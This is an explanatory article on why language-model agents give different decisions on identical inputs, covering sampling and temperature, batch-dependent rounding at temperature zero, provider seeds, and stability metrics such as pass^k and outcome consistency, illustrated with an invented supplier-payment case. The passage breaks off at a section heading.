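# Run-to-run variation in the decisions of language-model agents, and the risk of letting one category trigger an irreversible payment

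## Agents, categories and a payment case run twice

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses the next step. Developers build such agents to answer customers, sort compliance alerts and process refunds. An agent given the same case twice can pay an invoice in one run and hold it in the next. This run-to-run variation is a nuisance when the agent is drafting an email, but with an irreversible bank transfer it can determine whether a company loses the money. The risk grows when the agent has to answer a complicated case with a single word, such as PAY.

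### Tokens, temperature and tools

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text. In the first stage of training, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, the model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. The model actually processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. For Claude, Anthropic's model, a token is roughly 3.5 characters of English.

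At each step the model gives every possible next token a numerical score. Software then converts the scores into probabilities, as Noble explains in *What is LLM temperature?*, an introduction for IBM. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and starts again. This draw, called sampling, is much of the reason a second attempt can differ from the first. One different token early on gives the model a different text to continue from.

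Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score by the temperature before turning scores into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the leading candidate more likely to be drawn and a high one makes the others more likely. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is drawn about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% at 0.5 and about 62% at 2. At zero, the software picks the token with the highest score.

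Setting the temperature to 0.0 does not quite eliminate the variation. An Anthropic API page gives the default as 1.0 and warns that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0, because small numerical differences in the servers' calculations can still change a choice.

Customers can't always turn temperature down. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that reasoning models, which generate working before they answer, offer users no temperature setting. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference for programmers, lists an "effort" setting that runs from low to max, but no temperature setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the newer model ignores any temperature a program sends.

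A claim that the temperature was set to zero is therefore worth checking. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial tasks. The logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Anthropic models, but the requests had omitted the setting, so those models ran at the provider's default.

An agent does more than generate text. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that use LLMs to reason, plan, and act". They act through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, generated by the model, that names a function and supplies its inputs. Ordinary code carries out the request. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own.

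In an example from the company's programming reference, a user asks where the S&P 500 stands today. The model generates a request for a function named get_stock_price, with the index's ticker symbol as input. The developer's code looks up the price and sends it back, and the model continues with the price added to its input. An agent repeats this cycle until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit. The experiment in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) allowed up to ten rounds.

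A run is one complete execution of the agent on a case, from input to final decision. Even a short run contains many choices, such as whether to call a tool, which tool to call, and what inputs to give it. Mohammadi and colleagues list these as separate skills to test. The model makes each choice by sampling tokens, so two runs can differ at any of them.

### One value from a fixed list

A model can't pay anybody by itself. Ordinary code reads the model's output and sends an instruction to a bank, and such code is bad at extracting a decision from a paragraph of prose. Anthropic advises developers who are searching free text for a decision to make the decision a tool call with a schema instead. A schema is a formal description of the fields a reply must contain and the values each field may take.

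For a decision, the schema often has just one field with a short list of permitted values. Programmers call this list an enum, short for enumeration. An output that must be exactly one value from the list is a single-category decision. The program sends the money if the value is PAY and doesn't send it if the value is HOLD.

OpenAI's earlier "JSON mode" made well-formed output more likely, but *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) acknowledges that it did not guarantee a reply would fit a particular schema. Developers therefore could not always count on getting a value from the list. The replacement does guarantee a fit, and OpenAI's current guide to the feature, *Structured Outputs*, says developers need not worry about a missing field or an invented enum value.

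One way to provide such a guarantee is to restrict sampling to tokens that fit the schema. Willison describes tools that do this for openly available models in *OpenAI*, a note on the launch. Suppose the schema allows only four words, but the most likely continuation is a sentence such as "someone should phone the supplier first". The software blocks that sentence and chooses among the four words according to their relative probabilities, so the program always gets a usable value.

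Passing schema validation does not show that the value is a good one, because PAY and HOLD both fit the schema. A developer who sees every reply pass knows that the replies are readable, but not whether the next run would return the same word.

Despite the guarantee of form, OpenAI warns that a reply may not match the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit partway through. The developer has to decide what the program does with an unusable reply, and this choice can be easy to overlook. In Khatchadourian's experiments, whenever the software could not find an allowed label, it filled in the last one on the task's list, which was "investigate" for compliance alerts and "quarantine" for faulty data. Both are fairly cautious. His basic logs did not distinguish these defaults from labels the model had generated. A payment program that used the same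 rule with a list ending in PAY would send money every time it could not find an allowed label in the reply.

### The supplier's new bank account

The following case is invented, as are all its figures.

A company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. A supplier emails to say that its bank account has changed. The supplier's $48,000 invoice is due today. The agent can look up the company's records, and it must finish with one of four values: PAY, HOLD, REJECT or ESCALATE.

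Four questions are in play:

- Does the company owe the debt? Yes.
- Does the new account belong to the supplier? Unknown: nobody has verified it.
- Is the amount within the agent's authority? Yes, since the agent's limit is $50,000.
- What does delay cost? A late fee of $480, or 1% of the invoice.

Each of these is an axis, meaning a question that somebody could answer separately from the others. For example, the debt can be genuine while the account belongs to a thief. But the output allows only one word, which has to represent four answers, one of which is "nobody knows".

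Now suppose that the company runs the agent 100 times on exactly this case, with the payment step disconnected.

| Final decision | What the program would do next | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PAY | Send $48,000 to the new account | 15 |
| HOLD | Leave the invoice unpaid for now | 55 |
| REJECT | Refuse the payment request | 5 |
| ESCALATE | Pass the case to a member of staff | 25 |

These frequencies estimate the agent's decision distribution, the probability of each possible decision when the agent runs the same case many times. HOLD is the most common decision, but it accounts for only slightly more than half of the runs.

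The decision differs between two of the hundred runs, even though the supplier, invoice and email are the same. In both, the agent retrieves the same invoice and supplier record. In the first, the model's working text begins with the change of account, notes that no one has confirmed it, and ends with HOLD. In the second, the text begins with the debt, moves on to the agent's limit and today's deadline, and ends with PAY.

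A flip occurs when two runs on identical input end in different final decisions. If the frequencies in the table are the true probabilities and the runs are independent, two runs agree 39% of the time (the sum of the squares of the four probabilities) and differ 61% of the time. Many flips do little harm. For example, HOLD and ESCALATE both leave the money in the company's account, though they create different work for the staff. The flips to worry about are those in which exactly one run ends in PAY, which make up about a quarter of all pairs of runs.

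In ordinary use the company would not see this variation, because it would run the agent once and act on the one word it received. If that word was HOLD, the accounts department would reasonably conclude that the agent is careful about changed bank details. The company would not see any of the 15 runs in 100 that end in PAY until its single run was one of them, and it would then make the payment.

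### Three differences that look alike

People who say that an agent "gives different answers" may mean any of three things, only one of which is run-to-run variation in decisions.

An agent's wording can change between runs while its decision stays the same. Two runs might both return HOLD, with one explanation stating that the bank details await confirmation and the other that no one has phoned the supplier. University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) gives an example in which a model was asked three times, at low temperature, for an unconventional cat's name. It offered Sir Whiskerflame each time, twice with "von Purrington" attached and twice with "How about" in front. A program that used only the first two words of the name would have received the same result all three times.

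The steps an agent takes can also vary when its decision does not, and this variation is less trivial. Khatchadourian describes an invented data record with a negative trade price, which Claude Sonnet 4 handled three times. All three runs ended in "quarantine", but only in the first did the agent also call a simulated tool for escalating the problem to a human. A member of staff might therefore have heard about the problem in only one run out of three.

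Sensitivity to wording differs from run-to-run variation because the input itself changes. If the supplier wrote "we have moved banks" instead of "our bank account has changed", the agent might pay in one case and hold the payment in the other. Rabanser and colleagues call resistance to such changes prompt robustness, and give the example of a customer who says "end my plan" rather than "cancel my subscription". They tested it with five paraphrases of each task's instructions, and measured consistency separately by running each unchanged task five times. Mohammadi and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, using "consistency" for repeated runs of the same task and "robustness" for varied input.

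The remaining cases are flips, in which an agent makes different decisions on identical input. They are harder to explain away because differences in the supplier's phrasing can't have caused them.

A test that runs each version of an email only once can mistake run-to-run variation for sensitivity to wording. Suppose an engineer runs the original email once and gets HOLD, runs a paraphrase once and gets PAY, and reports that the agent is sensitive to phrasing. With the distribution above, two runs of the *same* email would differ 61% of the time. The engineer needs to run each version repeatedly and compare the distributions.

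"Identical input" also has to cover more than the email. Khatchadourian's list of things to hold fixed includes the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the stopping rule, the code that reads the final answer, and the state of whatever the tools consult. If a clerk updates the supplier's record between two runs, the second agent has new evidence, and a different decision may be proper. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* avoided this problem by using ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, which leaves the model as the only source of variation. Khatchadourian points out that replaying a fixed list of old tool responses would not be enough, because the agent may make a different request the second time.

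Khatchadourian points out that "a constant wrong answer has perfect agreement." In one of his tests, the model Granite 3.3 received the same recorded label in all eight runs of each of 50 invented compliance alerts. It called no tools in any of those 400 runs, so it never consulted the sanctions check, the customer profile or the risk score. In the supplier case, an agent that returned PAY 100 times out of 100 would be perfectly consistent, but it would send $48,000 to an unverified account every time.

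## Why identical inputs give different decisions

In the invented supplier case, the agent paid in 15 out of 100 runs. Several mechanisms can produce a figure like that, and removing one may not remove the others.

### Drawing a word from a distribution

Programmers call the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities softmax. If token i has the score s_i and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing that token is

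p_i = exp(s_i / T) / (exp(s_1 / T) + exp(s_2 / T) + … + exp(s_n / T))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and n is the number of tokens the model can choose from. The exponential makes every probability positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With only two candidates, their probabilities at a given temperature depend only on the gap between their scores. If HOLD scores 1 more than PAY, HOLD is exp(1/T) times as likely, where T is the temperature. That ratio is 2.72 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 7.39 to 1 at 0.5, which gives the earlier figures of 73% and 88%. At 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, and PAY almost never comes up.

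A low temperature helps much less when the scores are close, because the probabilities depend on the gap between the scores divided by the temperature. If HOLD leads by only 0.1, the split at a temperature of 0.1 is again 73% to 27%. At a temperature of 1, it is about 52.5% to 47.5%. This is a near tie, where two options are almost equally probable and a small disturbance changes the choice.

An agent restricted to an enum still samples its answer at random. This is true even if it has to answer the supplier case without reasoning first and each of the four permitted words is a single token.

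| Next token | Probability without the restriction | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|
| PAY | 3% | 15% |
| HOLD | 11% | 55% |
| REJECT | 1% | 5% |
| ESCALATE | 5% | 25% |
| Anything else | 80% | 0% |

The software sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking), then divides the four remaining probabilities by their total, 20%, so that they add up to 1 again. HOLD remains 11/3 times as likely as PAY. The choice among the four words is still random, and the output doesn't show that 80% of the probability was originally on other tokens.

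### Rounding errors at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a model does not sample tokens at random, so the same request should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why it often doesn't.

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, a program added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model adds long lists of numbers for every token it generates,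 so a change in the order can slightly shift the scores it gives to possible next tokens.

The lab found that the order in which cores finish on a graphics processor (GPU) is an inadequate explanation for the variation, though a common one. A GPU has many cores working at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result each time. Some GPU operations do give results that depend on which core finishes first, but generating text with a typical model doesn't need them.

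The order of addition can change with the number of other customers' requests the server is handling. The server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can compute one request's sum from start to finish. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits a single sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals, which changes the rounding. A customer who sends the same request twice can't know how busy the server was each time.

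Rounding error usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the top token's score leads by far more than the error. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding error can change the choice, and the model then generates every later token from different preceding text.

The lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

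The lab then rewrote the kernels to be batch-invariant, meaning that they add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a kernel might always divide a list of 1,000 items into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces according to how many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The variation disappeared when the lab changed only the kernels, which is strong evidence about the cause. The experiment is weak evidence about how often a decision would flip, because the lab used one prompt and one model and compared whole texts rather than decisions. The texts did not disagree about the fact at the point where they first diverged, since Queens is in New York City. A payment agent's decision could change if the near tie came at the start of its reasoning, between a sentence about the debt and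 a sentence about the new bank account.

Making outputs repeatable slows generation. With a smaller model on one GPU, the lab timed 1,000 requests of roughly 100 output tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with an improved kernel took 42. The improved version was thus about 60% slower than the standard software, though the lab had made little effort to optimise its code. Outputs are also guaranteed to repeat only on the same hardware and software, because a different GPU or a new version of the software library may round differently.

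### Seeds and what providers promise

A company that runs an openly available model on its own servers can get repeatable output if it accepts the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving such models. The mode builds on the Thinking Machines kernels. If a company instead uses a model through an API, it depends on what the provider offers.

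Some providers offer a seed, a number that sets the starting point of the random-number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers, but it does not fix the model's scores. Suppose the software chooses HOLD whenever the random number is below 0.7311, and the number is 0.7310. A rounding difference in the scores that moves the boundary to 0.7309 changes the decision from HOLD to PAY, even though the random number is the same.

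In *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, whose text dates from November 2023, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to make outputs repeatable. Each response carries a fingerprint that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers, which the company says it may change a few times a year. If the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match, outputs will "mostly be identical". OpenAI may be phasing out the seed, though this comes from a customer's account rather than a company announcement. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reports that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in one of its interfaces and left it out of another, Responses.

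Microsoft's *reproducible output* covers the seed in the company's Azure cloud service, where it is still a preview feature. Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer outputs generally vary more. The Feynman experiment suggests that this is partly because a longer text has more places where a near tie can occur.

Cohere, another model provider, makes a stronger promise. Its guide to predictable outputs says that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, although model updates may invalidate the seed. Cohere's *Temperature* also says that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". Given the Thinking Machines result, a customer should test that claim before relying on it.

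Customers can't remove the random draw from reasoning models that have no temperature setting, so they get whatever randomness the provider has chosen. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a developer discussion on OpenAI's forum, the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. One exception in the developers' table is GPT-5.2, which accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". Removing the randomness would make decisions repeatable but not necessarily safe.

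### Variation that begins in the reasoning

Most agents generate some working before the final word, and the probability of each final word depends on that working. The overall probability of PAY is a sum over every reasoning path the model might generate:

P(PAY) = sum over all paths r of P(r) × P(PAY | r)

P(r) is the probability that the model generates path r, and P(PAY | r) is the probability of PAY once it has done so.

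For the supplier case, suppose that 20% of paths never mention the change of bank account, and that 70% of those end in PAY. The other 80% of paths do mention it, and only 1.25% of those end in PAY. The total is

0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.0125 = 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.15

This is the same 15% as in the masking example, but fourteen of every fifteen payments now come from paths that missed the new account. The error behind most payments therefore occurs before the model reaches the final word.

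An engineer who looks only at the probability of the final word in a single run will therefore misjudge how likely the agent is to pay. That probability is 70% for PAY in some runs and 1.25% in others, while the agent's overall probability of choosing PAY is 15%, a figure that appears in no single run. If the model misses the account change, it may give PAY a high probability, and nothing in the program's data will indicate that another run would have detected the problem.

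Making only the final word deterministic would increase bad payments. If the software always took the most probable final word, every path that missed the account change would end in PAY and no other path would, so the share of runs ending in PAY would rise from 15% to 20%. In the masking example, where the agent answers without any working, the same setting would reduce that share from 15% to zero, because HOLD is always the most probable word. The company needs to know which case applies before it changes the settings.

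### How differences build up over many steps

An agent that reads an email, looks up an invoice and checks a supplier's record may take 20 steps to reach a decision. Suppose that when two runs have matched so far, the next step also matches with probability 0.99. The probability that they match for all 20 steps is then 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 0.82, so nearly one pair in five will diverge somewhere. Over 100 steps, only about 37% of pairs would match throughout.

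These figures measure differences in the paths agents take, and a different path doesn't always change the decision. An agent that fails to check the supplier's record at step 3 can recover by checking it at step 15, for example. But some differences affect every later step. If the agent never checks the record, it never sees the old account number and continues without the fact that would have exposed the change. Measuring how often a different path changes the decision requires running agents repeatedly.

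There is some evidence that long runs do fail more randomly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated models' errors into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's typical answer, which it repeats from run to run. Variance is the scatter of individual runs around that typical answer. The two parts add up to the total:

error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when all its errors are inconsistent. Suppose HOLD is the right decision in the supplier case. The simplest version of the measure calculates bias from the agent's most common decision, which is also HOLD, so the agent has no bias. All of its errors on this case, including the 15 payments, are variance.

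Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included difficult science questions, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which agents repair faults in real software and automated tests check the result. The random share of the errors was higher in groups of questions where the models' reasoning was longer on average. On SWE-bench, the random share rose with the number of actions the agents took.

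When attempts at the same question or task were split at their median length, the longer attempts had a substantially higher random share of errors on both the science questions and SWE-bench, although their average scores were similar to those of the shorter attempts. Comparing attempts at the same question or task controls for difficulty, which might otherwise explain the pattern because harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning.

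The SWE-bench result is more useful than the science-test result for studying identical inputs. In the science test, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, so some of the variance may come from sensitivity to the input. They describe no such change for SWE-bench.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* doubts that the comparison of attempts reveals anything about the models. It points out that a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can support more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This is a reasonable objection to a causal claim. The correlation could still help a company decide which runs to examine, but it doesn't show that shorter reasoning would make the company's agent steadier. When Hägele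 and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

### Whether more capable models vary less

The findings on capability are less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the share of errors that were random fell as models grew. On the hardest questions it tended to rise, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. In these models, greater size reduced bias (consistent error) much faster than variance (random error).

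The random share of an agent's errors can rise even as the agent makes fewer random errors. Suppose an old agent makes random errors on 5% of cases and other errors on 15%, while its replacement makes random errors on 3% and other errors on 1%. The random share of errors triples, from 25% to 75%, although random errors are less frequent. A company that pays invoices should care more about how often random errors occur than about their share of all errors.

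RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, makes the related complaint that, by this measure, a model with almost no errors could be highly "incoherent", while a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. He also argues that the paper's summary is selective about model size, because in most of the experiments the random share of error stayed level or fell as models grew. For the Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. He does not object to the main finding on length, which he thinks the paper could have reported honestly by itself.

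One co-author replied that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency". Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post. He said the revised post makes clear that the measure concerns only the share of error due to variance. The measure does not describe how total error changes with capability, or how consistent successful runs are with one another.

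*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises a further problem with the measure, which pools failures that have different causes and fixes. In the supplier case, a payment caused by an unlucky final draw and one caused by overlooking the new account both count as variance, but a lower temperature at the last word would prevent only the first.

The paper supports the conclusion that more of these models' failure was random on tasks that required long reasoning or many actions. It doesn't show that a more capable agent will change its decision more often between identical runs. The commercial models in the study date from 2025, so a company using a newer one would have to measure how much that model's decisions vary.

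### Inputs that only look identical

Some apparent flips occur because something in the model's input other than the user's request has changed.

Tools are a common source of such changes. If the agent searches the web for the supplier's phone number, the search engine may return different pages from one day to the next. A database lookup may time out in one run, leaving the agent to continue without the supplier's record. *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability* lists other possible sources, including the ranking of retrieved documents and the instructions that a developer's software adds to the request. The essay is weak evidence because it reports no measurements and the LessWrong forum's automated filter rejected it, but engineers can check each item in their own logs.

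The model or the servers behind it may change too, and a company that records only the model's name may miss the change.

Intermediaries can alter a request as well. On June 22, 2026, OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to other companies' models, began passing on a setting that controls how much effort Claude 4.6 and newer models put into a task. Until then it had ignored that setting. The same request sent on June 21 and June 23 could have produced answers based on different amounts of reasoning.

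This complicates the choice of when to repeat a case. If a company spreads its 100 runs over a month, it may mix the agent's own variation with the effects of updates. If it does them all in one quiet hour, updates are less of a problem, but server load may hardly change, so the company could miss some of the variation that customers see on a busy afternoon.

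## How stable agents' decisions are, and how this is measured

If a company runs the supplier case 100 times, the stability score for those same runs can range from 0.55 to less than 0.01, depending on the measure it uses.

### Measuring the spread of decisions

The simplest measure of stability is the share of runs that end in the most common decision. HOLD came up in 55 of the 100 runs, so the share is 0.55. This share doesn't depend on how the other 45 runs ended, so an agent that held the invoice 55 times and escalated it 45 times would also score 0.55, even though it never paid.

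The chance that two runs agree is the sum of the squared shares of all the decisions, which gave the 39% mentioned earlier.

A company can also count the pairs directly. A hundred runs form 4,950 pairs, of which 1,900 agree, or 38.4%. The figure from the squares is slightly higher because it includes each run paired with itself.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) turns this average over pairs into a formal statistic. Each pair of runs gets a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the analyst chooses how to score it. A payments team could count two runs as agreeing whenever both send the money or both keep it. Agreement in the supplier case would then be 74.5%, because HOLD, REJECT and ESCALATE would all count as agreeing with one another. The paper also provides a test of whether an agent is perfectly consistent. When decisions come from a fixed list,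 a single run with a different decision shows that the agent is not, so the estimate is more useful here than the test.

Normalised entropy measures how evenly the decisions are spread over the options. For n options with probabilities p_1 to p_n, and with ln as the natural logarithm, it is

−(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_n ln p_n) / ln n

The result is 0 when every run ends the same way and 1 when all the options are equally common. In the supplier case it is 1.11 / 1.39, or 0.80, which is high because the agent used all four words, two of them often.

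A stricter measure is the chance that all runs in a set agree. For eight runs, this is the sum of the eighth powers of the shares, or 0.84%, and for three runs it is 18.6%. A company that ran the case only three times would have a nearly one-in-five chance of seeing three identical decisions, and might then conclude that the agent was stable.

Of these figures, only the version that separates sending the money from keeping it depends on which decision got which count. If PAY had come up 55 times and HOLD 15 times, the other figures would be the same, even though most runs would send $48,000 to an unverified account.

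### Decision determinism

Khatchadourian combines an agent's results across many test cases in two ways, both designed with audits in mind.

His run-level decision determinism treats the first run of each case as the record, calculates the share of runs that match it, and averages over the cases. In the supplier case, the score would be 0.55 if the first run ended in HOLD and 0.05 if it ended in REJECT. This is a reasonable model of an auditor who picks one old decision and asks the company to reproduce it. But the first run always matches itself, which inflates the score when researchers run each case only a few times. With a 39% chance that two runs agree, the expected score is 0.40 over 100 runs and 0.59 over three.

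Case-level decision determinism is the share of cases on which every run gives the same decision. A case fails whether one run in eight differs or the runs split evenly, so the score doesn't show how unstable the failed cases were. The score also tends to fall as the number of runs rises. Suppose an agent chooses between two decisions and picks one of them 90% of the time. Three runs will all match 73% of the time, but eight runs will do so only 43% of the time.

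Neither version takes any account of whether the decision was right.

### Counting successes

Other measures compare each run with a correct answer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*. It is the probability that all of k runs on a task succeed. In the benchmark's simulated customer-service tasks, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks things up and changes records. Software then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Researchers still use the measure, though these results are out of date.

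The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. If HOLD is the only correct decision in the supplier case, pass@8 is 99.8% and pass^8 is 0.8%. Pass@8 is useful to a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit payments, because a company can't make a payment eight times and keep the best one.

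To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run it n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

(number of ways to choose k from c) / (number of ways to choose k from n)

For example, if an agent succeeds at a task in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

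Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used this method on agents that operate desktop software and websites. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten runs on only about 36%.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 50%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 0.4%. Real agents fall somewhere between. In the computer-use study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of runs and solved 61.2% of tasks three times out of three. If every task had been equally hard for it, the latter figure would have been about 35%. Many of its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks,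 which a company could in principle identify and keep away from the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency. They illustrate the need for it with an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five attempts and denies it in the other two, under the same policy. If p is the share of runs on a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The refund agent scores 0.04 whichever answer is right. A benchmark's score is again the average of its tasks' scores.

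The result depends heavily on what counts as success. The supplier case could reasonably come out in any of these ways:

| Decisions counted as correct | Success rate | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD only | 55% | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| HOLD or ESCALATE | 80% | 16.8% | 0.36 |
| Anything except PAY | 85% | 27.2% | 0.49 |

In the first row, refusing the supplier's request and sending the money to a possible thief count equally as failures. Neither pass^k nor outcome consistency shows which wrong decision the agent made, so an agent whose 45 failures were all payments would get the same scores. An agent that paid in all 100 runs would have an outcome consistency of 1, though its pass^8 would be zero.

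The current formula for outcome consistency corrects an earlier one, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the study. The original formula overestimated the variance whenever a task's results were mixed. Dividing that variance by the largest value possible for the task's success rate gave a ratio above 1, and subtracting the ratio from 1 gave a negative score, which was rounded up to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored zero on that task, the same as one whose results were close to an even split. With the corrected formula, the agent that succeeded four times out of five scores 0.36. Four outside readers independently spotted the error.

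Even the corrected score is too high for an erratic agent when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so its average score over many tasks would be 0.2.

### Stability from a constant answer

The March 2026 version of Khatchadourian's study, which he carried out at IBM, reports 4,705 runs on three financial tasks. Each task has 50 invented cases and three possible decisions. In compliance triage, an agent reads an alert about a transaction and escalates, dismisses or investigates it. In another task, the agent approves, rejects or modifies a proposed trade, and in the remaining one it fixes, escalates or quarantines a faulty data record.

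The results for compliance triage were:

| Model | Alerts with the same decision in every run | Alerts with the same tool calls in every run | Accuracy of the majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 38.0% |
| Granite 3.3 (called no tools) | 100% | 100% | 34.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86% | 92% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 44% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 44% | 68.7% |
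| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 40.9% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 66% | 52.0% |

Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that a company can run on its own computers, gave the same decision for each alert on every run, but most of those decisions were wrong. It answered "investigate" in 76% of cases, although only 10 of the 50 alerts called for that. On the trading task, its decisions were again perfectly stable, but it chose "modify" 82% of the time and was right about 20% of the trades.

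On the compliance task, half of the alerts should have been dismissed, so a program that always returned "dismiss" would have had perfect determinism and 50% accuracy. That is more accurate than five of the seven models. On the data task, an automatic fix was the correct decision in 30 of 50 cases, so always choosing it would have been right 60% of the time. The best of the five models tested was right 43.2% of the time. The always-dismiss program would still be unfit for compliance work despite its perfect determinism, because it would dismiss every sanctions alert.

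Some of Qwen's consistency may come from Khatchadourian's software, which replaced unusable replies with default labels, including "investigate" and "modify". "Quarantine" was also a default label, and it was Claude Sonnet 4's recorded answer for 94% of the faulty data records, with 84% determinism and 14% accuracy. The models may have preferred these labels, or the software may have supplied some of them. A company measuring stability should count unusable replies separately, as *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does in its framework for testing yes-or-no classification.

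Khatchadourian uses normalised entropy to detect constant answers, measuring the spread of an agent's decisions across different alerts. Qwen scored 0.56 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.94. A perfect agent would also have scored 0.94, because the correct answers were 15 escalations, 25 dismissals and 10 investigations. A very low value across many cases may mean that the agent is ignoring the evidence, whereas a low value across repeated runs of one case means that the agent is steady. Any entropy figure therefore needs to be reported with which of the two it measures.

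Other researchers have found stable errors too. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models over 8,000 runs and found that consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers, but not on hard tasks. Agents behaved consistently in 61 combinations of a hard task and a model, and the marking software scored 52 of these as wrong. Some of those 52 answers were correct but worded differently from the expected one. The paper classes about 70% of them as genuine cases of an agent settling on a wrong answer.

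*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) argues that checking for agreement can't detect consistent errors. Its experiments altered each question slightly, for example by reordering the answer options, rather than repeating it exactly, but the same reasoning applies to exact repeats. If an agent overlooks the supplier's new bank account every time, every run will approve the payment, and their agreement won't reveal the mistake.

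### Stability and accuracy

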